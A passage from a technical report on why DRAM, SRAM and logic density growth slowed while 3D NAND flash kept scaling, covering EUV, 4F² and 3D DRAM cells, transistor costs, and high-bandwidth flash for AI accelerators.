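Each shrink also became more expensive. Pawlowski compares the moves from 50 to 30 nanometres and from 30 to 20, each of which roughly doubled the bits on a wafer. The first move raised the number of printing masks, the number of other steps for each critical mask, and the factory space needed per wafer by roughly 10–40%, and the second raised them by 35% to more than 110%. A factory of a given size therefore produced fewer wafers after each move, which offset part of the saving from fitting more bits on each wafer.

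The newest printing method, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, uses light of a much shorter wavelength. It can print patterns in one exposure that otherwise take several. Logic makers adopted it first, although DRAM makers had previously led in fine printing. *SRAM vs DRAM scaling compared* attributes DRAM makers' later adoption to the high cost of the machines and their customers' sensitivity to price.

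EUV did little for DRAM density. Samsung brought it in at 1z and SK hynix at 1α, but Patel and colleagues find no significant jump in density at either point. Micron reached 0.435 gigabits per mm² at 1β without EUV, which it introduced one generation later, according to 金融界's *美光总裁称不做4F²架构，将沿6F²路径并开发3D DRAM* (2026), a Chinese report on a technical presentation by the company. If printing had been the main limit, the makers with EUV should have moved clearly ahead. EUV can't strengthen a cell's signal or etch a deeper hole. It probably helped more with cost, by replacing repeated exposures, and it will matter more for density as F shrinks further.

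### Prices from 2010 to 2024, and three remaining makers

When 16-gigabit chips first sold in volume in 2016, they cost about $3 per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues report that the price then rose to nearly $5 and was back at around $3 in 2024.

Over a longer period the price did fall, though estimates of how fast differ. Patel and colleagues also say it fell tenfold in a decade. That would put the price at around $30 in 2014, which is inconsistent with $3 in 2016. Pawlowski's trend of an 8% fall each year is more plausible. With a price of $3 in 2024, it implies about $10 in 2010. At that rate a dollar buys about 9% more bits each year, which is close to the recent growth in density. The earlier price decline of 29% a year also matched the density growth of its time.

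Prices fell faster just before the shortage that began in late 2025. Ma and Patterson find that the price per gigabyte of DDR4, the standard before DDR5, fell 46% between 2022 and 2025, or about 19% a year. Part of this drop was probably due to the usual price cycle, since density grew only half as fast.

Over the same decades, most DRAM makers left the business. In the mid-1990s, the ten largest of more than 20 makers held 80% of the market. By 2024, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together held more than 95%. Patel and colleagues blame the slowdown for much of this. With density growing by only 9% a year, the latest equipment no longer gives a newcomer much of a cost advantage, and the newcomer still has to survive years of low prices. Makers of advanced logic could cover rising costs by charging more for each new generation, but DRAM makers found this harder because their chips were nearly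 interchangeable.

The main newcomer is CXMT, a Chinese firm that now ranks fourth in the world. US-led export controls keep it from buying EUV machines, so it has more reason than the others to try a different kind of cell.

### Vertical transistors and the 4F² cell

In a 6F² cell the transistor lies flat, with its two contacts side by side. A 4F² cell is too small for this layout, so the transistor stands upright. The bit line runs underneath it, the word line wraps around its middle, and the capacitor sits on top. Current flows up from the bit line to the capacitor.

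A 4F² cell takes up two thirds of the area of a 6F² cell with the same F, so 50% more cells fit in the same space. (Patel and colleagues give the theoretical gain as 30%, which looks like a slip.) The gain for a whole chip is smaller. If cells fill half of the die and the other circuits stay the same size, the die shrinks to 83% of its original area and density rises by 20%, which is no more than an ordinary generation now brings.

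The larger gain could come from wafer bonding, in which the maker builds the cells on one wafer and the amplifiers and other circuits on another, then joins the two face to face. If cells and circuits each took half of the old die, this would double the bits per unit of area, even with 6F² cells. But the maker has to process two wafers and bond them, so the cost per bit would fall much less than density rises, if it fell at all.

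On 21 October 2026 Micron's president, Scott DeBoer, announced that the company would not use the 4F² cell, which it had researched for about two decades, citing complexity and cost. Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM* reports that Micron concluded the design has no meaningful density advantage. DeBoer called some comparisons of 4F² with 6F² "smoke and mirrors".

Micron argues that the capacitors must keep a minimum distance from one another, whatever lies beneath them. 金融界 reports Micron's figure of more than 1,500 capacitors across a hair 50 micrometres wide, which puts them about 33 nanometres apart. At that spacing, about a billion fit into a square millimetre. Since cells cover half of the chip, the whole chip would hold around half a gigabit per mm², slightly more than Micron's previous generation. Capacitor spacing therefore seems to set the density.

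If so, 4F² helps mainly by allowing coarser printing. CXMT demonstrated a 4F² chip with an F of 18 nanometres in late 2023. Its cell takes up 4 × 18², or about 1,300 square nanometres. A 6F² cell of the same area would need an F of 14.7 nanometres. That difference is much more valuable to a company without EUV machines than to one that has them. EconoTimes' *Samsung and CXMT Advance 4F² DRAM as Micron Develops 3D Options* (2026) likewise links CXMT's choice to the export controls.

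But Samsung and SK hynix can buy EUV machines, and both are still working on 4F². 이 describes capacitor spacing as the main difficulty for them too, and says Samsung hopes to get around it by combining upright transistors with wafer bonding. Samsung is also studying indium gallium zinc oxide, which leaks less than silicon. A cell that leaks less can use a smaller capacitor, which might allow closer spacing. Micron's argument is strong unless new materials reduce the capacitor size needed, which would weaken it. Micron also has an interest in playing down a technology that its competitors plan to sell.

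The table shows the makers' plans as of early December 2026. Most of the dates come from EconoTimes. *Samsung advances 1d DRAM roadmap; pilot production eyed by end-2027* (Tsai, 2026) gives the date for Samsung's next conventional generation, and *Samsung, SK Hynix diverge on cell design for sub-10nm DRAM in 2028* (Wang, 2026) gives the date for SK hynix.

| Maker | Plan | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 4F² cells in DDR5 server modules | samples by the end of 2026 |
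| Samsung | one more conventional generation (1d) | first volume production by the end of 2027 |
| Samsung | 4F² cells, with wafer bonding under study | possibly 2028, according to an unnamed source |
| SK hynix | DRAM below 10 nanometres, where its roadmap puts 4F² cells and wafer bonding | 2028 |
| Micron | 6F² generation 1δ | second half of 2027 |
| Micron | 6F² with wafer bonding (1ε), then a finer form of EUV | no date |

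Samsung's date is the least certain. Its chief technology officer, Song Jai-hyuk, confirmed in October that the company was developing 4F², but according to *中이 띄운 차세대 D램 '4F²'…삼성도 개발하냐는 질문에 송재혁 "그렇다"* (권, 2026), it has published neither its progress nor a production schedule. CXMT's samples will be the first real test, but they will show only that the chip works. CXMT says that larger volumes depend on customers' tests and on demand. The chip's cost will depend largely on the share of dies that work, and outsiders won't be able to judge that cost until CXMT publishes the share or sells the chip at a profit for some time.

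### 3D DRAM

All of these plans still put one layer of cells on each wafer. In 3D DRAM, the maker builds many layers of cells on top of one another, as flash makers already do. Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM* reports that DeBoer told the October event that DRAM is "nearing atomic limits". Micron sees 3D DRAM as the way past those limits.

A capacitor 1,000 nanometres tall can't fit upright in a thin layer, so designers lay it on its side. Woo and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, the bit lines run vertically through all the layers and the word lines run horizontally within each layer. In the other, the word lines run vertically and the bit lines horizontally. Either way, the maker can increase density by adding layers while keeping F the same or even increasing it.

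A sideways capacitor 1,000 nanometres long in a strip 33 nanometres wide covers about 33,000 square nanometres, roughly 30 times the area of a current cell. By this rough estimate, a chip would need about 30 layers to match today's density and 60 to double it. A shorter, thicker capacitor would reduce the number of layers needed. Density grows with the number of layers and in principle has no fixed ceiling, but the maker has to etch through the whole stack and produce a working transistor and capacitor in every layer. A flash cell requires less because it has no capacitor.

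One estimate puts the arrival of commercial 3D DRAM at around 2030. The first chips may not be cheaper per bit. EconoTimes reports that the research firm Futurum cites the example of flash, which needed two or three generations before stacking cells lowered costs. If DRAM generations keep arriving about every two years and the same pattern holds, 3D DRAM would begin to lower costs in the mid-2030s. Flash is only a loose precedent, and the wait could be longer because the DRAM cell is harder to stack.

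Other researchers want to get rid of the ordinary capacitor. Choe mentions a cell with two transistors and no capacitor for 2028 or later. It would use the same low-leakage oxide that Samsung is studying. Micron has built a memory about as dense as its 1β DRAM, with capacitors that contain a ferroelectric, a material that stays polarised without power. In 2022, SK hynix and the flash maker Kioxia showed a magnetic memory with 0.49 gigabits per mm², slightly more than 1β. Patel and colleagues judge that neither memory can compete with DRAM yet. Micron's ferroelectric memory costs too much to make, and the magnetic memories on sale hold megabytes, while DRAM holds gigabytes.

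## From 2005: logic kept improving, but the memory on logic chips stopped shrinking

Logic density, the usual yardstick for DRAM's slowdown, has grown hardly any faster than DRAM density since 2020. Transistors per square millimetre have risen by about 10% a year, and DRAM bits per square millimetre by 9–10%. AI chips still became about 5,000 times faster at arithmetic between 2012 and 2024, mostly because designers changed what the transistors do. The SRAM on those chips has almost stopped shrinking.

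### What ended around 2005

The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor to 70%, its capacitance also drops to 70%. If they also cut the voltage to 70% and raise the clock speed by 43%, each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so each square millimetre of chip produces no more heat than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after the inventor of the one-transistor DRAM cell. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* dates the end of Dennard scaling to the 2000s.

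It ended because the voltage stopped falling. A transistor that switches on at a lower voltage leaks more when it is off, roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt, and by the mid-2000s leakage was already a large part of a chip's power use. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink and the same increase in clock speed double the power per square millimetre, and the shrink alone raises it by 43%. Clock speeds therefore levelled off, and designers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel.

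### How transistors kept getting denser

Leakage also made it harder to pack transistors more densely, because a shorter transistor is harder to switch off. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel and controls the current flowing through it. Chipmakers first turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In the 2-nanometre generation, they replaced the fin with a stack of thin sheets completely surrounded by the gate, a design called gate-all-around. EUV lithography meanwhile let them print finer wiring.

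Much of the gain came from layout. Designers build logic from small standard circuits, whose size depends on the height of a row and the distance between neighbouring gates. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives these as 240 and 57 nanometres in the 7-nanometre process of TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others). TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives about 138 and 45 nanometres for the 2-nanometre class. Row height therefore shrank by over 40%, partly because better transistors need fewer fins side by side, while gate spacing shrank by only a fifth.

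The usual formula for logic density is a weighted average of the transistor densities of two common circuits. A NAND gate, with four transistors in three gate spacings, counts for 60%, and a flip-flop, with 32 transistors in 19 gate spacings, counts for 40%. TSMC's N5 process has rows 210 nanometres high and gates 51 nanometres apart, which gives 124 million transistors per mm² for the NAND gate, 157 million for the flip-flop, and a weighted average of 138 million.

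The table shows four TSMC processes, whose names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. The first three logic densities come from Angstronomics and the last from TrendForce. The SRAM columns combine figures from TSMC and several analysts, introduced below.

| Process | Volume production | Logic density (million transistors per mm²) | SRAM cell (µm²) | SRAM with its circuits (megabits per mm²) |
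|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | 91 | 0.027 | 25 |
| N5 | 2020 | 138 | 0.021 | 32 |
| N3E | 2023 | 215 | 0.021 | about 35 |
| N2 | December 2025 | 236 | 0.021 | 38 |

From N5 to N2, logic density rose 1.7-fold in under six years, or about 10% a year. That is well below the 16% a year implied by Patel and colleagues' estimate. At 10% a year, density would grow only 2.6-fold in a decade.

The last step in the table is the least certain. TSMC says N2 is at least 1.15 times as dense as its 3-nanometre process, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) says this figure is for a mixed chip of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. If the analog part did not shrink, logic must have become about 25% denser, not the 10% in the table. However, *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) cites the chip designer MediaTek's figure of a 40% fall in logic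 area from N5 to N2, which is also a 1.7-fold gain in density. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* cites a much higher density for N2, 313 million, from the research firm TechInsights, but this can't be used to measure growth because it doesn't fit the other figures in the table.

TSMC's next full step, A14, promises 23% denser logic in 2028, which would keep growth below 10% a year.

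### Whether transistors still get cheaper

For decades the cost of a transistor fell by 20–30% a year, according to the economist Flamm, but analysts disagree about what has happened since. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the cost per transistor was still falling at 3 and 2 nanometres. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had earlier published a less optimistic estimate in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022), which calculated that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer. The densest logic gained 56% in density, so its transistors became roughly 15% cheaper, the weakest improvement for a major process in over 50 years. A mixed chip gained only 30% in density, so its cost per transistor barely changed.

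Others think the decline stopped much earlier. Milind Shah of Google told a conference in 2023 that the cost had been flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Or-Bach, who reported the remark, had predicted the same thing in 2014. He runs a company that develops 3D chips as an alternative to shrinking. Older graphs of rising costs are weak evidence. Greg Yeric of Arm traced all of them to one consultancy's model, according to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software.

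Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make on N5 and will cost around $11 on TSMC's A16 process, due in volume production in 2027. These figures also come from a consultancy's model, and Bajarin is more confident in the direction than in the amounts. Large dies raise the cost per transistor because a single defect can ruin more silicon.

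The arithmetic is simple. If the share of working dies stays the same, the cost per transistor changes by

new wafer price / old wafer price ÷ density gain

Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, puts the volume price of a 3-nanometre wafer thousands of dollars below $20,000. Assuming a price of $18,000 and TSMC's density gain of 1.15 for N2, transistors get cheaper only if an N2 wafer costs less than $20,700 (18,000 × 1.15). They would cost 21% more at $25,000 and 45% more at the widely reported $30,000. Jones thinks $30,000 is too high for large customers, but Patel and colleagues would be right about 2 nanometres only if the price were far below that.

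They could still be right about TSMC's own costs, since a wafer's price includes TSMC's profit. Wang (2026) reports in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* that demand for AI chips has given TSMC and Samsung more power to set prices. But for a company buying whole chips, the cost per transistor seems more likely to be flat or rising than falling.

This changes the comparison with memory. DRAM prices fell by about 8% a year from 2010 to 2024, so on cost per unit DRAM may actually have done better than logic. (A newer transistor does use less energy, whereas a bit of storage is still just a bit.)

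### Why SRAM stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell has six transistors. Four form two inverters, circuits that each output the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the pair holds a one or a zero for as long as the power is on, without refreshing. The other two transistors connect the cell to a pair of bit lines.

To read the cell, the chip charges both bit lines and turns on the connecting transistors. The side of the cell that holds a zero then drains its line. The transistor that drains it has to be stronger than the connecting transistor, or charge from the line can flip the cell. To write, the chip forces one line to zero, and the connecting transistor has to overpower the transistor that holds that side of the cell high. A weaker connecting transistor therefore makes reading safer but writing less reliable.

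Small transistors vary more than large ones, as they do in DRAM's sense amplifiers, and these random differences can upset this balance. A 256-megabit array has about 268 million cells, so if one in a million failed, about 268 would be faulty. Designers could make all the transistors larger or raise the voltage, but the first would take more area and the second more power.

Fins made the balance harder to set because each transistor must have a whole number of them. Logic became denser partly by using fewer fins per transistor, but the densest SRAM cells already used only one. An SRAM cell also has four transistors of one electrical type and two of the other. Ahmad and colleagues say this uneven split requires special layout rules and wastes space. DRAM makers can tune their whole process for the memory cell, but SRAM has to use a process that also suits logic.

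TSMC promised that its original 3-nanometre process would raise SRAM density by 20%, but the cell shrank by only 5%, to 0.0199 square micrometres. Patel and Ahmad report that N3E went back to N5's 0.021 because the smaller cell had reduced the share of working chips. Before N2's release, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave the N2 cell as 0.0175, but TSMC's *Memory*, a page listing the company's research, gives 0.021. Intel's competing 18A process also has a cell of 0.021.

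N2 still fits about 10% more SRAM into a given area, as the table shows, because TSMC shrank the circuits around the cells. LaPedus (2025) explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that gate-all-around transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on. That lets 512 cells share a bit line instead of 256, so the array needs fewer supporting circuits. Lammers gives a density of 32 megabits per mm² for N5. Multiplying density by cell area shows that cells fill about 67% of the array on N5 and about 80% on N2. Without a smaller cell, removing all the remaining supporting circuits would raise density by only another 25%.

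From N5 to N2, SRAM density grew by about 3% a year, a third of DRAM's rate. SRAM, which sits on the logic chip itself, is therefore the memory that fell furthest behind logic.

### More area for the same cache

A 100 mm² chip on N5 with TSMC's standard mix has 50 mm² of logic, 30 of SRAM and 20 of analog circuits. If the same design moves to N3E, the logic shrinks to 32 mm² and the SRAM to 28. The analog circuits would shrink to 18 with the 10% density gain TSMC originally promised at 3 nanometres. The chip then covers 78 mm², and SRAM takes up 36% of it instead of 30%, though it holds no more data. Since an N3E wafer costs 35% more, each bit of SRAM costs about 25% more. SRAM's share stays roughly the same on N2, but only because logic density improved less than it had at 3 nanometres.

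Designers can accept the higher cost, include less cache, or move the cache onto a separate die. A chip with less cache has to fetch data from DRAM more often. A separate cache die can use an older, cheaper process, and AMD has bonded one to some of its processors since 2022. Designers of an accelerator that holds a whole model in SRAM have to accept the full cost.

SRAM density shows some signs of improving. MediaTek has designed a ten-transistor cell whose mirrored pairs contain equal numbers of both transistor types. Ahmad and colleagues report that it is 22–63% denser than a standard eight-transistor cell, which is larger than the six-transistor design. TSMC says that a chip combining logic, SRAM and analog circuits will be 1.2 times as dense on A14 as on N2, almost as large a gain as for logic alone. To reach that figure, SRAM density would have to rise by around 13%, unless analog circuits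 shrink more than logic.

### Where 5,000 times more arithmetic came from

Nvidia's best chip in 2012 could do about 4 trillion operations a second, and its B200 of 2024 could do 20,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) splits this growth into five factors. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, so he knows the designs in detail but also has a reason to emphasise them. Because the factors multiply, the table also converts each into doublings.

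| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Specialised instructions, mainly for matrices | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4,800 | 12.2 |

The process contributed 1.6 of 12.2 doublings, or about 9.6% a year, close to the recent growth of DRAM density. Dally explains in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk (2026) that this factor measures performance per watt, so it combines transistor density and clock speed in a way that can't be separated. The spacing of the metal wires shrank almost threefold, which could allow up to nine times as many transistors in the same area. But with voltage nearly fixed, a chip can't run all of them at full speed without using more power. Nvidia did allow some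 increase in power. Performance rose 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold, so power per chip must have risen about fourfold.

Lower precision saves so much energy because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Language models still work well at lower precision if designers scale the numbers carefully.

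Matrix instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of one instruction over many operations. Dally estimates that, on an older process, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while one multiplication and addition takes 1.5. Counting the multiplication and addition as two operations, the total is nearly 16 picojoules per operation. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices does 128 operations using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. That is about 1.1 picojoules per operation, or one-fourteenth as much.

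The total overstates progress on any fixed task. A 4-bit operation does less than a 32-bit one, and skipping zeros helps only if enough of a model's weights are zero. Without those two factors, the gain is 75-fold, or a doubling about every two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which tracks number formats separately, finds a doubling every 2.3 years. Even this slower growth comes more from matrix instructions than from better transistors.

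Memory benefits less from these methods. Storing a number in 4 bits instead of 32 lets a memory chip hold or deliver eight times as many numbers, while Dally credits the same change with 32 times as much arithmetic. Matrix instructions don't help memory chips, because they save work that those chips don't do. Memory makers can put more dies in a package, as Nvidia did, but they have to pay for each die.

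## From 2007: flash stopped shrinking and was rebuilt upwards

NAND flash cells also became almost impossible to shrink further, but manufacturers got around the limit by stacking them. From 2016 to 2026, flash density rose almost sevenfold, or about 21% a year, while DRAM density grew 9–10% a year. Some of the same companies make both, so the difference has a lot to do with the cell itself.

### How one cell holds several bits

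A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer between its gate and its channel. In flat flash this layer was a floating gate, a tiny piece of silicon surrounded by insulator. Electrons trapped there raise the transistor's threshold, the gate voltage at which it starts to conduct. To read the cell, the chip applies a gate voltage that lies between two possible thresholds and checks whether current flows.

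In DRAM the stored charge is the signal, but in flash it controls a current from the chip's power supply. A flash cell therefore needs only a small number of electrons, and reading leaves them in place.

The chip writes by applying around 20 volts, which pulls electrons through the insulator, and erases by pushing them back out. Each passage slightly damages the insulator, so flash eventually wears out.

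Storing more bits in each cell makes flash cheaper, but also slower and less durable. A cell needs 2^b threshold levels to store b bits. Going from three bits to four adds a third to the capacity but doubles the number of levels from 8 to 16, so the gap between levels shrinks by more than half. The chip then has to add charge in smaller steps when it writes and compare the cell with more voltages when it reads.

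The cells sit in long strings and share a connection at each end. This saves space, but to read one cell the chip has to turn on all the other cells in its string. The chip also reads a whole row, called a page, at once. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of flash attached to AI chips, uses 4-kilobyte pages. In the simulation, with one bit per cell, reading a page takes 1–2 microseconds and writing one takes about 50. The chip can't overwrite a page until it has erased the whole block of pages around it, which takes about 3 milliseconds.

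### Why flat flash stopped near 15 nanometres

Pawlowski reports that the area of flat flash cells shrank by 32% a year until 2011, which raised density by 47% a year. After that, density took more than two years to double.

The main problem was the small number of electrons. Adding N electrons to a floating gate raises the threshold by

ΔV = N × q / C

where q is the charge of an electron and C is the capacitance between the floating gate and the control gate above it. Take 5 attofarads as a plausible round figure for a cell near 16 nanometres. One electron then shifts the threshold by 0.032 volts. If eight levels are spread over 5 volts, neighbouring levels are 0.71 volts apart, or about 22 electrons. With 16 levels the gap is only about 10 electrons. A DRAM cell, by comparison, holds about 40,000.

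Pawlowski's 2019 chart shows electrons per level for generations of flat flash from 90 to 16 nanometres, on a scale from 1,024 down to 4. Pawlowski saw diminishing returns below 16 nanometres, where the loss of a single electron would have been detectable in a cell storing three bits.

Neighbouring cells also interfered with each other. Two adjacent floating gates act as a small capacitor, so adding charge to one shifts the apparent threshold of the other. If 5% of a neighbour's change carries over, a 5-volt change shifts the cell's threshold by 0.25 volts, a third of the gap between levels. The share that carries over grows as the gates get closer, so each shrink made the interference worse. It also left fewer electrons in each cell, which made the cell less able to tolerate interference.

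### One hole, hundreds of cells

In 2007 engineers at Toshiba, whose flash business is now Kioxia, presented a design in which the string of cells runs vertically. They called it bit-cost scalable, or BiCS, a name that Kioxia and its manufacturing partner Sandisk still use. Samsung brought the first vertical flash to market in 2013. The process commonly used today works roughly as follows.

1. The maker coats the wafer with alternating thin films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, one pair for each layer of cells.
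2. It etches billions of narrow holes through the whole stack.
3. It lines each hole with an insulator, a film that traps electrons, a second and thinner insulator, and finally silicon for the channel.
4. It cuts slits through the stack, dissolves the nitride through them and fills the gaps with metal. Each metal sheet is now a word line that surrounds every hole it meets.
5. It cuts the edge of the stack into a staircase, so that a vertical contact can reach each sheet.

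A cell forms wherever a hole passes through a metal sheet, so etching and lining the hole once makes every cell in that column.

The stacked cells are much larger than the flat ones they replaced. Sandisk (2026) reports that its newest design, BiCS10, has 332 layers and stores three bits per cell and more than 29 gigabits per mm². That is about 29 million columns per mm², so each column takes up around 34,000 square nanometres, including its share of the staircase and slits. A flat cell with lines 15 nanometres wide took up 4 × 15², or 900 square nanometres. But each column holds 332 cells, so each cell uses only about 100 square nanometres of the chip's surface. A flat chip would need lines 5 nanometres wide to match that.

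Wider spacing solved the electron problem too, because larger cells hold more charge. It also made printing easier, because the holes in 3D flash are far enough apart for older machines, whereas a flat chip with finer lines needed several exposures for each critical pattern. Stacking lowered the cost per bit because all the layers shared the printing, etching and lining steps. If the maker had to do those steps separately for every layer, a chip with twice the layers would cost about twice as much and the cost per bit would barely fall.

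### Slower growth since 2018

Pawlowski lists stacks of 24, 32, 48, 64, 96 and 128 layers, with the count rising by 33% and 50% in alternate years until 2018. In 2015, density returned to doubling every two years, but by 2019 Pawlowski thought its growth had probably dropped below that rate again.

The table compares growth before and after. For density, it uses a 768-gigabit chip from Pawlowski's data, which Micron presented in 2016, and Sandisk's BiCS8 and BiCS10, which customers received as samples in 2023 and 2026. Sandisk says BiCS10 is 59% denser than BiCS8, which implies a density of about 18 gigabits per mm² for BiCS8.

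| Measure | Period | Change | Per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2013–2018 | 24 to 128 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Layers | 2018–2026 | 128 to 332 | 13% | 5.8 years |
| Bits per mm² | 2016–2026 | 4.3 to 29 gigabits | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Bits per mm² (Sandisk) | 2023–2026 | 18 to 29 gigabits | 15% | 4.9 years |

BiCS8 has 218 layers, so BiCS10 has 52% more. The extra layers therefore account for nearly all of the 59% gain in density, and packing the columns and circuits more tightly added only about 4%. SK hynix may have more layers than Sandisk, since *SK hynix, Sandisk unveil standards for high-bandwidth flash memory* (Nam, 2026) lists a 375-layer wafer among its topics.

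Ma and Patterson say, without citing a source, that flash capacity still doubles every three years, which would be 26% a year. Density has grown more slowly than that over the past decade, and Sandisk's recent rate is well below it. The capacity of Sandisk's three-bit die was one terabit in both BiCS8 and BiCS10, because Sandisk used the higher density to make the die smaller.

The claim does hold for whole drives. Samsung's largest drive of 2018 held 30.72 terabytes and Kioxia's largest of 2025 held 245.76, so capacity doubled every two and a half years. Makers achieved this partly by putting more dies in each drive, and the buyer pays for every die. Ma and Patterson are right that flash has been growing faster than DRAM, but a doubling time of four to five years is a safer guess for density.

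### Why each extra layer saves less

Some of a wafer's cost doesn't depend on the number of layers. This includes the wafer itself, the circuits that control the cells and the wiring on top. Call this fixed cost A, the cost of one more layer c, and the bits in each layer b. With n layers, the cost per bit is

(A + c × n) / (b × n) = c/b + A/(b × n)

Extra layers spread the fixed cost over more bits, but they can't bring the cost per bit below c/b. If the fixed cost equalled the cost of 100 layers, going from 24 layers to 48 would cut the cost per bit by 40%, while going from 166 to 332 would cut it by only 19%. The numbers are invented, but any fixed cost gives the same pattern.

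In practice c also rises as the stack grows. At about 45 nanometres per layer, 332 layers are about 15 micrometres thick, and the holes are only around 100 nanometres wide. Etching slows with depth because it is harder for the reactive gas to reach the bottom and for the waste to get out. The hole also tends to narrow, bulge or bend, so cells at the top and bottom of a column behave differently.

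Makers avoid very deep holes by building the stack in two or more decks. They deposit and etch one deck, then build the next on top and line up its holes with those below. Each deck needs its own etch and alignment, which reduces the saving that made stacking attractive.

Hundreds of films also pull on the wafer and bend it, which makes printing and bonding less accurate. Every added film takes machine time, so a factory with the same equipment finishes fewer wafers a month. The current in a longer string passes through more cells, which weakens the signal. Makers can thin the layers to shorten the stack, but that moves the cells above and below each other closer together and brings back the interference that affected flat flash.

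Sandisk has responded partly with wafer bonding, which lets it improve the circuits separately from the cells. Its BiCS9 joins older BiCS8 cells to circuits based on BiCS10, which raises speed without the expense of a new stack.

Flash makers don't publish their cost per bit, and prices are a poor substitute. Sandisk (2026) told investors in August that it expects gross margins of about 80% for its 2028 to 2030 financial years. At that margin, customers would pay about five times what the flash costs to make.

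### Why DRAM makers couldn't copy it

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make both DRAM and flash, and they buy deposition and etching machines for both from the same few suppliers. Yet over the past decade their flash improved much faster than their DRAM. The comparison isn't perfect, because buyers of flash accept slow access and controllers correct many of its errors, but it makes weak management or poor tools an unlikely explanation for DRAM's slowdown.

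DRAM cells are harder to stack than flash cells. Flash traps electrons in an insulating film, where they stay put, so one continuous film can serve a whole column of cells. DRAM stores charge in a capacitor, which needs a conducting plate. A continuous plate would connect all the cells in the column, so the maker has to form a separate one in every layer. Each plate also has to be large to give a readable signal.

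The transistor is also a problem, because the silicon deposited in a flash hole consists of many small crystals and leaks more than the single crystal in a DRAM transistor. This hardly matters in flash, where the stored electrons sit behind an insulator, but in DRAM the stored charge would escape through the transistor. DRAM cells also cannot share a string, because a capacitor's small charge would spread out along it before reaching the bit line. Each cell in 3D DRAM therefore needs its own capacitor and its own connection, which makes each layer much more work to build.

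### Flash with the bandwidth of HBM

An ordinary flash card is far too slow to feed an accelerator directly. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies, and places the stack next to the accelerator. Sandisk proposed HBF, and SK hynix later joined the effort. The table uses Ma and Patterson's approximate figures.

| | One HBF stack | One HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
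| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB a second | 1,638 GB a second |
| Time to read everything once | 0.31 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Delay before data arrives | microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Power | under 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Write endurance | low | high |

TrendForce (2026) reports that the first HBF specification, published in August 2026, allows stacks of 8 or 16 dies and bandwidths from about 0.4 to 3 terabytes a second. Sandisk says HBF uses about as much power as HBM4, a lower figure than Ma and Patterson's upper limit.

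The high bandwidth comes from reading in many places at once. Makers divide each flash die into planes that can each read a page independently. *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) assumes 4-kilobyte pages and a 4-microsecond read, so one plane supplies about 1 gigabyte a second. Matching the 4.8 terabytes a second of Nvidia's H200 accelerator takes 4,916 planes reading at once.

HBF designs also store only one bit per cell, which makes them faster and longer-lasting but requires three times as many cells per gigabyte as ordinary three-bit flash. Their extra planes also need more circuitry. Wang (2026), in *HBF could cut AI memory costs but squeeze NAND supply*, estimates that HBF costs about a tenth as much per gigabyte to manufacture as HBM4, but warns that it could use far more wafer capacity than conventional flash.

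More capacity at the same bandwidth doesn't speed up a model that reads all of its weights for every token. Such a model would produce only about three tokens a second for a single user if it filled the HBF stack. HBF is better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If a model that filled the stack read 5% of its weights per token, it could produce about 64 tokens a second.

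### What the simulations found

Three papers from 2026 simulated how HBF might work in practice. The researchers had no real device to measure, and they assumed very different read delays. Oliveira and colleagues assumed 1–2 microseconds, Wang and colleagues assumed 4, and Yu, Wong and colleagues assumed 20 in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (2026).

All three try to hide the delay by fetching data before the accelerator needs it. This works well when the order of reads is predictable, but the order is less predictable in a mixture-of-experts model, where the choice of experts depends on the text. Oliveira and colleagues replaced a fixed schedule of fetches with a controller that follows the accelerator's actual requests. Decode ran 2.2 times as fast as on a system with only HBM, and 6.2 times as fast as on an earlier design that combined HBM with HBF. These ratios suggest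 that the earlier design ran at only about a third of the speed of HBM alone, so adding HBF can slow decode if its reads are badly timed.

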